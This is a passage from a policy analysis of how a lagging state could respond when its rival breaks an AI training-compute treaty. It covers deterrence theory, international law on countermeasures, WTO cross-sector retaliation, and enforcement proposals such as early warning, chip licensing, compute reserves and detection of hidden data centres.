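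Hendrycks and Khoja disagree, arguing that a state with superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. Fearon's argument seems stronger for the AI that a single breach is likely to produce, because its owner would still have to build and deploy any new weapons. But Mueller stresses that a government acts on what it believes about a rival's AI. It could therefore attack because it fears losing its nuclear deterrent, even if that fear is mistaken.

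In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) compared three scenarios and judged war unlikely. They found that a preventive war was somewhat more likely to be fought to preserve a monopoly on advanced AI than to prevent one. A revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion about preventive attacks. If they are right, the leading state may be more likely to attack than the lagging one.

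### Unclear red lines and poor visibility

A red line is a threshold that a state says it will not let its rival cross. Wildeford and Delaney argue that MAIM has no red line as clear as a nuclear launch. The leading state could make its models a little larger each time, so that no single increase would seem worth a war. They compare this to slicing a salami.

The lagging state may also struggle to see what its rival is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of American analysts who notice China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. The United States could then sabotage a harmless project. It is just as possible to miss a real advance, because a better algorithm leaves no trace in chip purchases or satellite pictures. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1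 surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Rehman and colleagues, quoted by Mazarr, feared that constant suspicion would produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja propose the intelligence recursion as a red line. They expect it to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to react. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. The generals haven't defined how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the US power grid. But the same vague threat should also discourage China from hacking a power plant that supplies an American data centre.

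They concede more on visibility. They agree that poor information makes early or mistaken attacks more likely, but blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. That may be a fair defence of their policy advice, but as a forecast it gives less reason to hope for a stable standoff, because the lagging state is prepared to attack and often unsure whether it should.

### What an agreed limit changes

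A training limit would supply part of the missing red line. Both governments would have accepted the same number in advance, and a run of 10^26 FLOP is plainly over a ceiling of 10^24. Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, draws a critical distinction between a pre-emptive strike and a threat to enforce a standard that someone has violated. He recommends a range of responses, each with a clear trigger, and reserves threats of force for extreme cases.

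Other states can use the line to tell whether a rule has been broken, but not how much danger the breach creates. A run 10% over the ceiling is a breach, yet few people would believe a threat to bomb a data centre over it. The leading state could therefore still advance in small steps, exceeding the ceiling slightly, waiting for the protests to fade and then going further. The lagging state would have better grounds for complaint than it had without a treaty, but it would find it just as hard to decide when a breach was worth a dangerous response.

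A ceiling on the size of training runs would also leave some dangerous work unrestricted. It doesn't directly stop a country from using its existing models to do AI research, which is how an intelligence recursion would begin, or from making gains through better training methods. The lagging state could therefore face the loss of power it fears most even though no one had breached the ceiling.

A low ceiling is also easier to break in secret. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s need only about 6 megawatts, roughly the power use of 5,500 American homes, and think a government could probably hide a cluster of that size. At half speed, those chips would pass 10^24 FLOP in about five days but would need well over a year to pass 10^26. So although a low ceiling binds both countries more equally, it would force the lagging state to search for much smaller sites. The draft treaty's ban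 on unmonitored clusters would help, since an undeclared cluster is a violation whatever its chips are doing, but the lagging state would still have to find the cluster.

An agreed limit should reduce honest misunderstandings about what each side considers unacceptable. It could also make restraint harder, because a lagging state that has publicly called training runs above a certain size a threat to its survival may worry that ignoring one would make its other commitments look empty.

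### Delaney's estimate

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Delaney broke the MAIM argument into three claims and gave each a rough probability. The second and third probabilities assume that the earlier claims are true.

| Claim | Delaney's estimate | Chance that every claim so far is true |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | About 70% | 70% |
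| China attacks, and delays American AI by at least six months | About 60% | 42% |
| The United States backs down to avoid a world war | About 60% | 25% |

The first claim holds only if China's leaders expect either the fall of the Communist Party or the end of China as a great power. They would have to believe that a small lead in AI can grow into military supremacy, and notice in time that the United States was approaching it. Delaney thinks China's intelligence services could follow American progress closely, but notes that influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that current methods will lead to superintelligence. Mazarr reports that most accounts of Chinese official thinking describe a gradual contest in which no decisive defeat is approaching.

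For the second claim to be true, China would have to distrust any American promise not to abuse such power, and fear that power more than retaliation. Its attacks would also have to work, because Delaney counts only those that cause a delay of at least six months. He thinks the strategic case for attacking is strong, but that governments would find it psychologically and institutionally hard to start. A war over Taiwan would make starting easier.

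The third claim depends on American voters and leaders caring more about avoiding a major war than about dominating China. Delaney thinks a settlement would be easier to reach if China accepted limits on its own AI in return. He also warns that American leaders might see backing down as weakness, or might mistake China's threats for a bluff.

The final 25% is the chance that MAIM restrains the United States. The chance that China escalates is higher. Delaney's estimates imply that if the United States presses ahead, there is a 42% chance of attacks that cause a delay of at least six months, and a 17% chance that such attacks occur and the United States still refuses to back down. The 42% excludes attacks that fail to cause a delay that long. These figures rest on one analyst's rough judgments. If each of the three estimates were ten percentage points lower, the final figure would fall from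 25% to 15%.

A breach of a training limit could raise or lower the estimates, and its size probably matters more than the fact that it occurred. Few Chinese leaders would expect to lose nearly all their power because of a run slightly over the ceiling. If that lowered the chance of Delaney's first claim to 20%, the chance of a damaging attack would fall to 12%. With a very large run, the first claim might stay at 70% while the clear violation raised the second to 80%, which would put the chance of a damaging attack at 56%.

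### Lagging states differ

China has the widest choice of responses. It can restrict exports that the United States needs, it has capable hackers and nuclear weapons, and its AI industry is strong enough that it can reasonably hope to catch up. It can therefore show its anger in several ways before considering an attack on a data centre. It also has a lot to lose from a wider conflict, including its trade with the United States and US allies.

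Russia has fewer peaceful options. It trades too little with the United States for trade measures to hurt much, so it would have to rely mainly on cyber operations and its nuclear forces. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it cannot otherwise compete. Hendrycks and Khoja go further and say that a country in Russia's position might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. If Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, Russia's arsenal gives it a good reason not to start such a war, since it would remain very hard to conquer. Russia might also react to a breach of a US-China treaty that it had never signed.

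Most other countries can neither put strong trade pressure on the United States nor threaten it with force. Some could lose the most from a rival's AI because they have no nuclear weapons to protect them. But the preventive motive depends on both what a state could gain by fighting now and what it expects to lose later, and these states would gain very little by fighting. They are more likely to protest, look to a stronger ally or accept the breach.

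### The facts in dispute

Several factual questions divide the two predictions. One is whether a breach would give the leading state a lasting lead. This matters because a state that can catch up within months has little reason to risk war. Another is whether the lagging state could detect a banned run in time to stop it, and tell a dangerous run from a minor violation. The two camps also disagree about whether economic pressure or cyber sabotage could delay the run long enough to matter, and about how violently the leading state would respond.

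## The case for a limited and lawful answer outside AI

The lagging state has many choices between attacking a data centre and doing nothing, and international law already has rules for most of them. States often cannot answer a broken agreement in kind. A country that grows bananas and imports none, for example, cannot respond to a barrier against its bananas by blocking banana imports. Lawyers have therefore had to work out when a wronged state may respond in a different field, and how strongly. Their rules support the view that such a response, though it spreads the dispute, can stay mild if it is in proportion to the breach and stops when the breach does. The evidence comes from treaties, legal commentary and a few decided cases, none of which involved AI.

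### Suspending the treaty

The most familiar remedy for a broken treaty is to stop observing it. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which sets out the general rules for treaties, lets a state terminate or suspend a two-party treaty, in whole or in part, if the other party commits a material breach, such as violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. A training run a hundred times over the ceiling would surely qualify, but lawyers could argue about one that exceeded it by 10%. The United States never ratified the convention but accepts many of its rules as customary law, which binds states because they generally follow it and regard it as binding.

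Suspension does little for a state that cannot reach the training limit, and it could even help the state that broke the treaty. Under Article 72, suspending a treaty releases both parties from it. If China answered an American breach by suspending the training limit, the United States could lawfully start further runs above it and would remain responsible only for the earlier run. Suspending just the inspection rules would be no better, because China would lose its right to inspect American data centres.

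The procedure is also slow. A state must give three months' written notice except in cases of "special urgency". If the other side objects, the two must seek a peaceful settlement. If the lagging state discovered a breach on day 60 of a 90-day run, ordinary notice would expire around day 150. It could plead urgency, but the leading state could still object.

### Retorsion

Retorsion is an unfriendly act that breaks no legal obligation. A government might recall its ambassador, cancel a summit, end a voluntary aid programme or stop selling goods that no agreement obliges it to sell. The government needs no proof of a breach, and it can act at once and as harshly as its obligations allow.

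If the training limit were only a political pledge, retorsion would be the lagging state's main lawful option. Breaking a political pledge does not breach international law, so it gives the other side no right to break the law in return. The November 2026 understanding between Trump and Xi on military uses of AI, as Bessent described it, appears to be such a pledge. Retorsion is limited because major trading partners usually have many legally binding commitments to each other, and many of the measures that would hurt most would violate one of them.

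### Countermeasures

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act, short of force, that a wronged state takes to make the wrongdoer comply again. Suppose China has promised by treaty to supply the United States with a mineral, and the United States then breaks a binding training limit. China could withhold the mineral until the United States stopped the training run. Unlike suspension, this would leave the United States bound by the training limit.

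The International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the conditions for countermeasures in Articles 49 to 54 of its rules on state responsibility. These articles are not a treaty, but courts and tribunals often rely on them. The World Trade Organization's appeal judges, for example, have called the rule on proportionality a recognised principle of customary law, according to the United Nations' *Article 51. Proportionality*.

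Under the Commission's rules, a state may take countermeasures only to induce compliance, not to punish. Compliance means ending the breach and repairing the harm. If it meant only ending the breach, the leading state could escape all pressure by finishing its run. Because it includes repair, the lagging state could keep up a countermeasure after day 90 to obtain reparation, and it could plausibly demand that the leading state delete the model. The lagging state would have to end the countermeasure once the leading state had complied.

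The wronged state must also, as far as possible, choose measures it can reverse. Withholding a shipment is much easier to reverse than destroying a factory. Before acting, the state must announce its decision, offer to negotiate and call on the other state to comply. In urgent cases it can skip the announcement and the offer, but not the call to comply. It may not threaten or use force, and it must continue to respect basic human rights, the safety of diplomats and any procedure the two sides have agreed for settling the dispute.

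A state that takes countermeasures does so at its own risk. If the lagging state misreads satellite pictures and withholds minerals over a training run that never happened, it becomes the wrongdoer, however sincere its mistake. The leading state could then take countermeasures against it. This gives the lagging state a reason to check its evidence, but checking takes time, and the run finishes in only 30 days.

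### Why the answer need not be in kind

The Commission considered requiring a wronged state to respond by suspending the same obligation or a closely related one, but decided against it. The final version of its commentary, *Countermeasures*, gives one reason that fits the compute gap almost exactly. Such a rule "assumes that the injured State will be in a position to impose the same" measure, and it may not be. The Commission added that some replies in kind would be inhumane; a state whose citizens have suffered abuse, for example, should not abuse foreigners in return.

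The Commission also noted that a response in the same field is more likely to be proportionate. Its example was a 1978 dispute between France and the United States over air travel, which IILJ's *Air Services Agreement Case* (2016) summarises. Pan American Airlines resumed a service from the US west coast to Paris and moved its passengers to a smaller plane in London. France objected that a 1946 agreement did not allow the change of plane, and French police intervened when Pan Am flew in anyway. In response, the United States ordered a halt to Air France's flights to Los Angeles.

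Three arbitrators upheld the American response in December 1978. They required "some degree of equivalence" between a countermeasure and the alleged breach, but accepted that they could judge this only roughly. The American order threatened to cost the French side more than Pan Am had lost. The arbitrators also gave weight to the principle at stake, because the United States had similar agreements with many other countries. They found the response not clearly disproportionate, though one of them, Paul Reuter, had serious doubts about this. A tribunal that took the same approach to an AI breach could consider the importance of upholding the ceiling as well as any loss the lagging state could prove.

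This case gives only limited support for answering a breach in a different field. Both governments had interfered with flights covered by the same agreement, so the arbitrators said they did not need to consider responses in other fields. They also warned that any countermeasure might provoke a further reaction and worsen the conflict, and wrote that using one should be "a wager on the wisdom, not on the weakness of the other Party". In 1978 the wager succeeded, and the two governments went to arbitration within months. But they were allies arguing about air routes, and rivals who believe an AI model could decide their future may be much less patient.

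A response in the same field as the breach can also be disproportionate. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary later abandoned the work, and Czechoslovakia diverted the river to complete a version of the project alone. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1997 that Hungary had broken the agreement, but that the diversion was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the river.

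A lagging state that wanted its response to stay close to AI could stop admitting American inspectors to its data centres. This would be easy to reverse and plainly connected to the breach, but it would hurt the United States very little and might look like preparation for a secret training run. Withholding materials used to make AI chips would have more effect and would still be clearly linked to AI. The measures that are easiest to defend as proportionate may therefore not put the most pressure on the leading state.

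### The WTO's rule for crossing into another sector

The World Trade Organization (WTO) goes further than general international law by setting out a procedure for retaliating in another field. Under Article 22.3 of its Dispute Settlement Understanding, a country that has won a case and still faces the offending measure should first retaliate in the same sector. All goods count as one sector, so a country wronged over bananas can raise its tariffs on cars. If retaliation in the same sector is not "practicable or effective", the country may move to another sector under the same agreement, for instance from banking to tourism. If that would not work either and the circumstances are serious enough, it may move to a different agreement, for instance from goods to copyright.

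Ecuador used this rule in 1999 in a dispute over banana import restrictions with the European Communities, the forerunner of the European Union. It argued that retaliating against European goods was not practicable or effective at the time, and asked to suspend obligations worth $450 million a year in services and intellectual property, including rights in sound recordings. The Europeans objected that Ecuador had not justified the move. According to the WTO's *Dispute Settlement Reports 2000* (2000), the arbitrators allowed Ecuador some discretion but insisted on checking that it had assessed the facts objectively and could plausibly have reached its conclusion. They also endorsed an earlier ruling that retaliation across sectors should remain the exception.

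A lagging state could make much the same argument about training, since it has nothing useful to withhold in the field where the breach occurred. A WTO member that retaliates in another field must still keep its retaliation equivalent to the loss it suffered. It needs authorisation before it starts, and it must stop when the other country removes the offending measure. It also may not decide for itself that a violation has taken place. But the WTO procedure covers only violations of WTO agreements, so an AI treaty would need its own version.

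### Putting a value on an AI breach

WTO arbitrators can usually start from lost trade, which they measure in money. A training run above a ceiling causes no comparable loss, and two other ways of valuing the breach would give a tribunal little help. The first is to use the cost of the computing. The 10^26 FLOP run in the earlier example uses about 26,000 H100s for 90 days, or 56 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that comes to about $112 million, which is tiny compared with the trade between the United States and China and probably far less than the model would be worth to the government that built it. The second is for the lagging state to claim that the model threatens its survival, which would justify almost any penalty.

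The right size for the penalty also depends on its purpose. In *Jurisprudential developments on the purpose of WTO suspension of obligations*, Tijmes finds that the general purpose of WTO retaliation is to induce compliance, but that arbitrators deciding how much to allow have mostly prioritized restoring the balance between the two countries. A penalty that restores the balance may be too small to deter a breach.

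The earlier deterrence example shows how this could happen. The breach causes the lagging state a loss of 2 per period and brings the leading state a gain of 6. Suppose the lagging state imposes a penalty equal to its own loss, with a one-in-four chance of ending each period. The penalty would last four periods on average and add up to 8. But a loss counts for a fifth less with each period of delay, so when the leading state decides whether to cheat, the penalty is worth only 4, or 5 if the lagging state's own training adds 0.5 per period. Either way, the leading state still gains by cheating. Deterrence requires a combined loss of 3 per period. The International Law Commission's test might allow that much, because it takes account of the seriousness of the breach as well as the injury, but strict WTO equivalence would not.

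Someone would also have to decide whether a breach had occurred and whether the response was proportionate. Neither the draft treaty's council nor the UN Security Council could do this, because the United States or China could block a decision in either body. An independent tribunal would be better suited, but it would need technical staff and the power to order a halt within days. It would also need evidence, and to provide it the lagging state might have to reveal how its spies found the training run.

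Under the Commission's rules, a lagging state that accepts a tribunal can keep its countermeasures in place during the proceedings for as long as the breach continues.

### Sorting the responses on day 60

The table applies these rules to a binding treaty and a breach that the lagging state can prove.

| Response | Legal position |
|---|---|
| Export ban | Lawful for goods that no trade agreement covers, otherwise disputed |
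| Temporary freeze of government assets | Probably lawful if proportionate |
| Cyber operation that interrupts the run without lasting damage | Disputed |
| Cyber operation that destroys equipment | Probably unlawful |
| Threat of missile strikes | Unlawful |

The export ban is hard to classify. WTO rules generally forbid export bans, with an exception for essential security interests, and governments disagree about how far WTO judges may question a state that relies on it. Calling the ban a countermeasure might not help. In a 2005 case about a Mexican tax on soft drinks, the European Communities called it a difficult question whether countermeasures could excuse a violation of WTO rules at all. Two food companies challenged the same tax before a separate tribunal, which ruled against Mexico in 2007. Mexico had defended the tax as a way to make the United States honour the North American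 Free Trade Agreement, but the tribunal found the tax disproportionate because Mexico could have applied pressure without infringing the protections it owed to foreign investors.

The Commission gives a temporary asset freeze as an example of an urgent countermeasure, because a government that expects a freeze could quickly move its money out of foreign banks. China would gain little from this, because the US government keeps few assets in China. American companies have far more there, but countermeasures must target the state responsible, and a company may have separate rights under an investment treaty. The United States could gain much more by freezing Chinese assets in reply, because China holds hundreds of billions of dollars in US government bonds.

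Cyber operations are the most contested category because states disagree about when an intrusion is unlawful. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) describes several positions. France and the African Union regard any unauthorised access to a country's computer systems as a violation of its sovereignty. Most Western states look for physical damage, a loss of function or interference with government functions. Britain does not accept that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace, and the United States has avoided committing itself. This leaves Washington more freedom for its own hackers, but would make it harder to explain why a quiet Chinese intrusion into an American AI data centre was illegal.

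States also have a duty not to coerce one another over matters that each is free to decide for itself. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen consider whether the United States could lawfully corrupt the data that China uses to train AI. They think this probably would not count as force, but might be unlawful coercion in some circumstances. They also doubt that the United States could justify it as a countermeasure, because developing AI usually breaks no rule.

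A binding training limit would change both of these points. A leading state that had agreed to the limit would no longer be free to decide whether to exceed it, so it could not so easily claim that the lagging state was interfering in its own affairs. And because a breach would be unlawful, the lagging state could defend some hacking as a countermeasure. It would still have to call on the leading state to stop first, and it would have to avoid permanent damage. Interrupting the power supply for a week might be lawful, but burning out thousands of chips probably would not be. Secret sabotage fits these rules poorly, because a government that blames its delays on an ordinary software bug will feel little pressure to comply.

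The threat of missile strikes is the clearest case. The UN Charter bans the threat of force as well as its use, and the ban applies to countermeasures too. According to Corn and Jensen, force is lawful only with the target state's consent, with the Security Council's authorisation, or in self-defence against an actual or imminent armed attack. They consider China's development of AI extremely unlikely to meet the test for self-defence, and the same reasoning would apply to an American project threatened by China. Training a model is not an attack, even if the finished model might later help its owner to attack.

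Hendrycks and colleagues want AI powers to clarify their escalation ladder in advance so that they don't misread each other. Under these legal rules, even threatening the missile strikes on that ladder is unlawful, while the legality of covert sabotage, a lower step, is disputed. A state that relied on MAIM to enforce a treaty would therefore be relying partly on threats that the UN Charter forbids.

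The rules could also help limit a dispute to one round. A lawful countermeasure is not a wrongful act, so it gives the leading state no right to take countermeasures in return. This works only if both governments agree about what happened. If the leading state denies the breach or considers the response excessive, it will see itself as the injured party and claim the same right to retaliate. Cyber operations are especially likely to cause this disagreement, and an export ban might too.

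### The objection that lawful answers are too slow and too weak

A lagging state that kept strictly to these rules might fail to stop the leading state from finishing its run. It could demand a halt on day 60 and freeze assets or stop exports the same day. But many factories hold stocks of imported materials, and a government willing to break a treaty over AI would probably accept some losses for the remaining 30 days of a 90-day run. A formal procedure like the WTO's would be far slower. A panel and appeal should normally take up to 12 months, the losing country may get about another 15 months to comply, and arbitration over the size of the retaliation can add two more. Retaliation starts only if the breach continues past the compliance deadline, so a state that trained for 90 days and then stopped might never face any.

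Supporters of a lawful response can reply that it can be worthwhile even if it does not stop the run. It can put pressure on the leading state until that state gives up the model, and it can make a second breach less attractive. Other countries can also help. The Commission left open whether states that a breach has not directly injured may take countermeasures, but any state may use retorsion, and governments that would never support sabotage might agree to restrict their own sales to the leading state. The lagging state can also decide beforehand which exports to stop and which accounts to freeze.

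This reply is strongest when the harm from a breach builds up gradually. If the model gives its owner a modest advantage for a few years, a penalty that takes six months to hurt may still persuade the owner to change course. Making sure the model is gone is harder, because a government could claim to have deleted it and keep a copy. Fearing this, the lagging state might refuse to lift its penalties, which would leave the leading state little reason to comply. If the finished model quickly gave its owner a decisive and lasting lead, even a severe penalty might arrive too late, and the lagging state would have a much stronger incentive to turn to unlawful measures before day 90.

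## The case for building the lagging state's answer into the agreement

How dangerous a breach becomes depends partly on how negotiators write the agreement. If the agreement doesn't specify what the weaker party may do when the stronger one cheats, the weaker party has to improvise in a crisis, perhaps with only weeks left before the banned run finishes. Negotiators could settle the response beforehand. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms that might help, but designed most of them to verify a treaty or to halt dangerous AI development everywhere. Most of the proposals supply only part of what a lagging state needs, which is a response it can carry out itself, in time and without force.

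### Earlier warning

In the day-60 example, the lagging state's main problem is that it learns of the run so late. Daley (2026), a professor at Western University in Canada, writes in *Proving the Negative* that a state has "information, not a warning" if it discovers a banned run only after its rival has trained and copied the model. He considers an agreement that would require the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance and let a joint technical body monitor them. Data centres would keep records that are hard to falsify, and the body would compare these with lists of chips. Daley wants checks during training, a fast way to challenge suspicious activity, and consequences that start small, such as extra inspections or a suspension of market access.

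If such checks caught the 10^26 FLOP run on day 5, the developer would have done less than 6% of the training, and the partly trained model would have used about six times the permitted compute instead of 67 times. The lagging state would have 85 days to respond instead of 30, which would give economic pressure more time to work.

Inspections also expose secrets, so governments may refuse them. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. They failed to agree, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify from a distance. Data centres raise a similar problem because the same chips may serve a company's customers, its secret research and the armed forces. Records that prove compliance could also show how quickly a country can mobilise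 its compute and where its bottlenecks are.

Daley expects this to become a cycle. A government that fears spying hands over less data, so its rival becomes less sure that it is complying and demands more access. Better software for analysing the data can make the cycle worse, because it extracts more secrets from the same records. The leading state also has reason to worry about sabotage, because a detailed picture of its data centres would help a rival plan it.

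Early warning gives the lagging state time without force, but that state still needs a way to respond. Extra inspections would require the leading state to admit the inspectors. Suspending market access is the only consequence on Daley's list that the lagging state could impose alone.

### Enforcement by a coalition

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets deadlines short enough for a 90-day run. A state accused of cheating must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the treaty's council orders a challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to a suspected site), the host must let the inspectors in within 24 hours.

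The council's two members, the United States and China, act only by consensus, so either could block an inspection of its own data centre. Either could also block the council's penalties, which include closer monitoring, the surrender of AI hardware and a call for sanctions. The arrangement might still work against a third country that tried to build a banned model.

Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has the opposite voting rule. Under the convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. A two-member council could not use this rule, because excluding the accused would leave the accuser to judge its own complaint. A larger council could decide without either of them. The draft allows the council to grow but keeps the consensus rule, so each new member would also get a veto.

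The draft does give the lagging state some power that requires no compute. If the United States broke the ceiling, Chinese inspectors could refuse to approve the smaller American runs that need their signature. China could also veto exemptions for larger projects, such as medical models. This is close to in-kind retaliation, and it would probably hurt the leading state more than the lagging one, because the leading state is likely to have more projects awaiting approval. But it works only while the leading state wants to appear compliant, because a government openly breaking the ceiling could train without the signatures.

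When the council is deadlocked, the draft allows any party with credible evidence of a serious violation to take "Protective Actions", including cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes. A state that acts must publicly explain its purpose, its targets and its conditions for stopping. The other parties promise not to retaliate against a measured action. If they kept that promise, an attack on a data centre would be less likely to start a war.

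The draft calls these actions a last resort, after trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. However, it drops this order in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", and a banned run with 30 days left surely qualifies. The lagging state could then go straight to sabotage or a strike. This gives it a response it can carry out alone and in time, but one that may involve force. A leading state that denied the breach would probably not accept that the attack was measured, and the council meant to review such actions would be deadlocked again.

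### Chips that need permission to keep working

Another approach is to build enforcement into the hardware. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called offline licensing. Each AI chip receives a budget of operations and counts the ones it performs. When the budget runs out, the chip stops or slows down sharply until its owner obtains a new licence from an outside authority. The owner can load the licence from a physical device, so the method works even in a data centre with no internet connection.

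Al Ramiah and colleagues would give control of the licences to a national regulator or a treaty body. Scher and colleagues' draft similarly includes a remote switch that would let the council disable chips if it could not verify compliance. Since the council acts by consensus, the United States could veto its use on American chips. With two-sided licences, every chip would need fresh permission from both Washington and Beijing, so a deadlock would stop the chips instead of leaving them running.

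In the day-60 example, if licences last a week and China refuses to renew them as soon as it discovers the run, the run stops by day 67, about three-quarters complete. If China had discovered it on day 5, the run would have stopped by day 12, with about 13% done. The licences would limit how long a breach could continue after the other side objected, but they would not prevent every breach, because a week's allowance for the 26,000 chips would still permit about eight times the ceiling. In the earlier deterrence example, the leading state gained 6 from a successful breach. If it expected to lose its licences long before the model was useful, it would have little to gain, and the lagging state would need less punishment to deter it.

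This is the only proposal here in which the compute gap favours the lagging state. If each country refused the other's licences, the leading state would lose the use of nine units of compute and the lagging state would lose one.

That advantage also makes the power easy to abuse. During a dispute over tariffs or Taiwan, China could refuse to renew American licences, and within a week American hospitals, banks and armed forces would lose the AI systems they relied on. A hacker who blocked renewals could do the same to both countries. A treaty could reduce the risk by limiting refusals to a named site, issuing long licences for essential services, or capping the number of refusals each year. But each of these limits would leave some chips running that a cheat could divert to a banned run.

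A third keyholder would be another safeguard. If any two of three keys could renew a licence, China would have to persuade the third keyholder to refuse renewal in order to stop an American run. This would protect the United States from blackmail, but China could no longer enforce the limit by itself.

A leading state might also break the locks. It would have the chips in its own buildings, and if it is the United States, its companies design most of the world's AI chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues think developers could have a version based on firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip, ready within a year, but they rate its resistance to tampering as low. A determined government might alter the firmware or forge licences. Tamper-proof hardware would take longer. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years for chips that could be monitored without inspectors. That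 estimate assumes the cheating state would face major consequences if its rival caught it, and a lagging state may be unable to guarantee them. Still, breaking the locks on tens of thousands of chips would probably take time, and inspectors who saw it happening could hardly mistake it for normal work.

### Penalties settled in advance

A treaty could also specify a penalty for each size of breach. For example, a run up to twice the ceiling might lead to extra inspections, a run up to ten times the ceiling to a loss of market access for AI services, and anything larger to fixed tariffs until the offender deleted the model. The draft treaty lists possible penalties but doesn't match them to particular breaches.

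A fixed schedule would settle what counts as a proportionate response before a breach made anyone angry. The leading state could still dispute the facts, but would find it harder to call a tariff excessive after approving the rate itself. The treaty could also treat a refusal to admit inspectors within 24 hours as a breach. The lagging state would then need to prove only that the leading state had turned inspectors away, and could keep its intelligence sources secret.

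Each government might also leave a deposit with a neutral country or bank. In the deterrence example, cheating left the leading state 4 ahead. A deposit of 4 would cancel that gain if the leading state were certain to lose the deposit for cheating. If the chance of losing it were only one in two, the deposit would have to be 8. A neutral party would have to decide when to hand over the money, so the lagging state could not collect it alone. Tariffs and market restrictions are less certain to hurt, but the lagging state can impose them without anyone else's approval.

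Simon Goldstein and Salib also want to use pressure, but at an earlier stage. They argue that the United States should be prepared to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. The threat is a way for the leading state to get the lagging one to negotiate, so a penalty for an American breach would have to come from a separate part of the agreement.

### Narrowing the compute gap

With more compute, the lagging state might be able to answer a breach in kind. The draft treaty would make transfers somewhat easier by giving sales of AI chips between members a presumption of approval, but it would not oblige anyone to sell. Transfers of chip-making equipment, which have a more lasting effect, would need the consent of every council member.

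A lagging state could not rely on commercial chip sales for enforcement, because the leading state could stop them just before it cheated. American chip sales to China have so far been commercial deals. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) describes an August 2025 arrangement that let Nvidia and AMD resume sales in exchange for 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 the US government approved the sale of a more capable Nvidia chip. *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (FDD, 2025) puts the government's share of that revenue at 25%, and adds that Chinese authorities reportedly planned to restrict purchases of some of the approved chips. Washington has since tightened the rules again.

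A reserve of compute would be more dependable. The two sides could place chips in a neutral country and release them to the victim of a breach. In the earlier example with a 9-to-1 gap, the leading state used three units of compute for 90 days. A lagging state that received two units from the reserve would also have three. If it started on day 60, it would finish on day 150 instead of day 330.

The reserve would be enormous, though. One unit represents all the lagging state's compute, which for China might be about 2 million H100s, or a tenth of the world total, so two units would be 4 million. At Scher and colleagues' 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 chips, they would cost around $125 billion, and the owners would have to replace them every few years. A much smaller reserve could match a 10^26 FLOP run, but China could already do a run of that size with its own chips.

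Releasing the reserve would also lead to a second banned model, trained in a hurry. If the two countries had signed the treaty because they feared such models, this would add to the danger they meant to prevent. The reserve might still be useful as a threat, since a leading state has less reason to cheat if its rival can quickly catch up. But it would need a neutral guardian to judge whether a breach had happened, because a lagging state could falsely claim one to get the chips.

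Sharing the benefits of AI is cheaper and less risky. The leading state might give the lagging state access to permitted models or a share of the income from them. This would give the lagging state a reason to want the agreement to last, but no means of enforcing it. The leading state could still withdraw the benefits.

### The enforcement breaking point

All these proposals become harder to enforce as developers learn to train capable models with less compute. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) define the enforcement breaking point as the level of compute at which a policy stops working. They divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing misuse of chips in monitored facilities, tracking new chips into those facilities, and finding hidden chips. They expect the last to fail first.

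According to Koopmanschap and Barten, outsiders can still find most data centres with around 10,000 H100s, partly because the cooling equipment is unusually large for the size of the building. Smaller sites are much harder to detect. They base this figure on a single study of satellite images, and intelligence agencies may do better. A government that tried to hide a site might conceal a larger one, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out secret facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

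The table shows what would happen to the 10^26 run if the compute needed for an equally capable model kept falling by a factor of three each year, assuming the chips work for 90 days at half speed.

| Years of progress | H100s needed | What Koopmanschap and Barten expect of a site that size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26,000 | Detectable unless its owner hides it well |
| 1 | 8,700 | Slightly below the size that satellites reliably reveal |
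| 3 | 960 | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 5 | 107 | Fits in roughly one 12-metre container |

Early warning would suffer most, because checks during training work only at sites that inspectors know about. Challenge inspections would not help much more, since someone has to suspect a particular building first. Penalties deter less when cheats are harder to catch. If the chance of losing the deposit fell from one in two to one in ten, the deposit in the earlier example would have to rise from 8 to 40.

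Licences should last longer because each chip carries its own lock, which works even in a hidden building. But older chips without locks would still work, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that there are on the order of a million AI chips that nobody can confidently trace. As the compute needed for a breach fell, fewer of those chips would be enough. Consumer graphics chips, which their analysis leaves out, might eventually be enough too.

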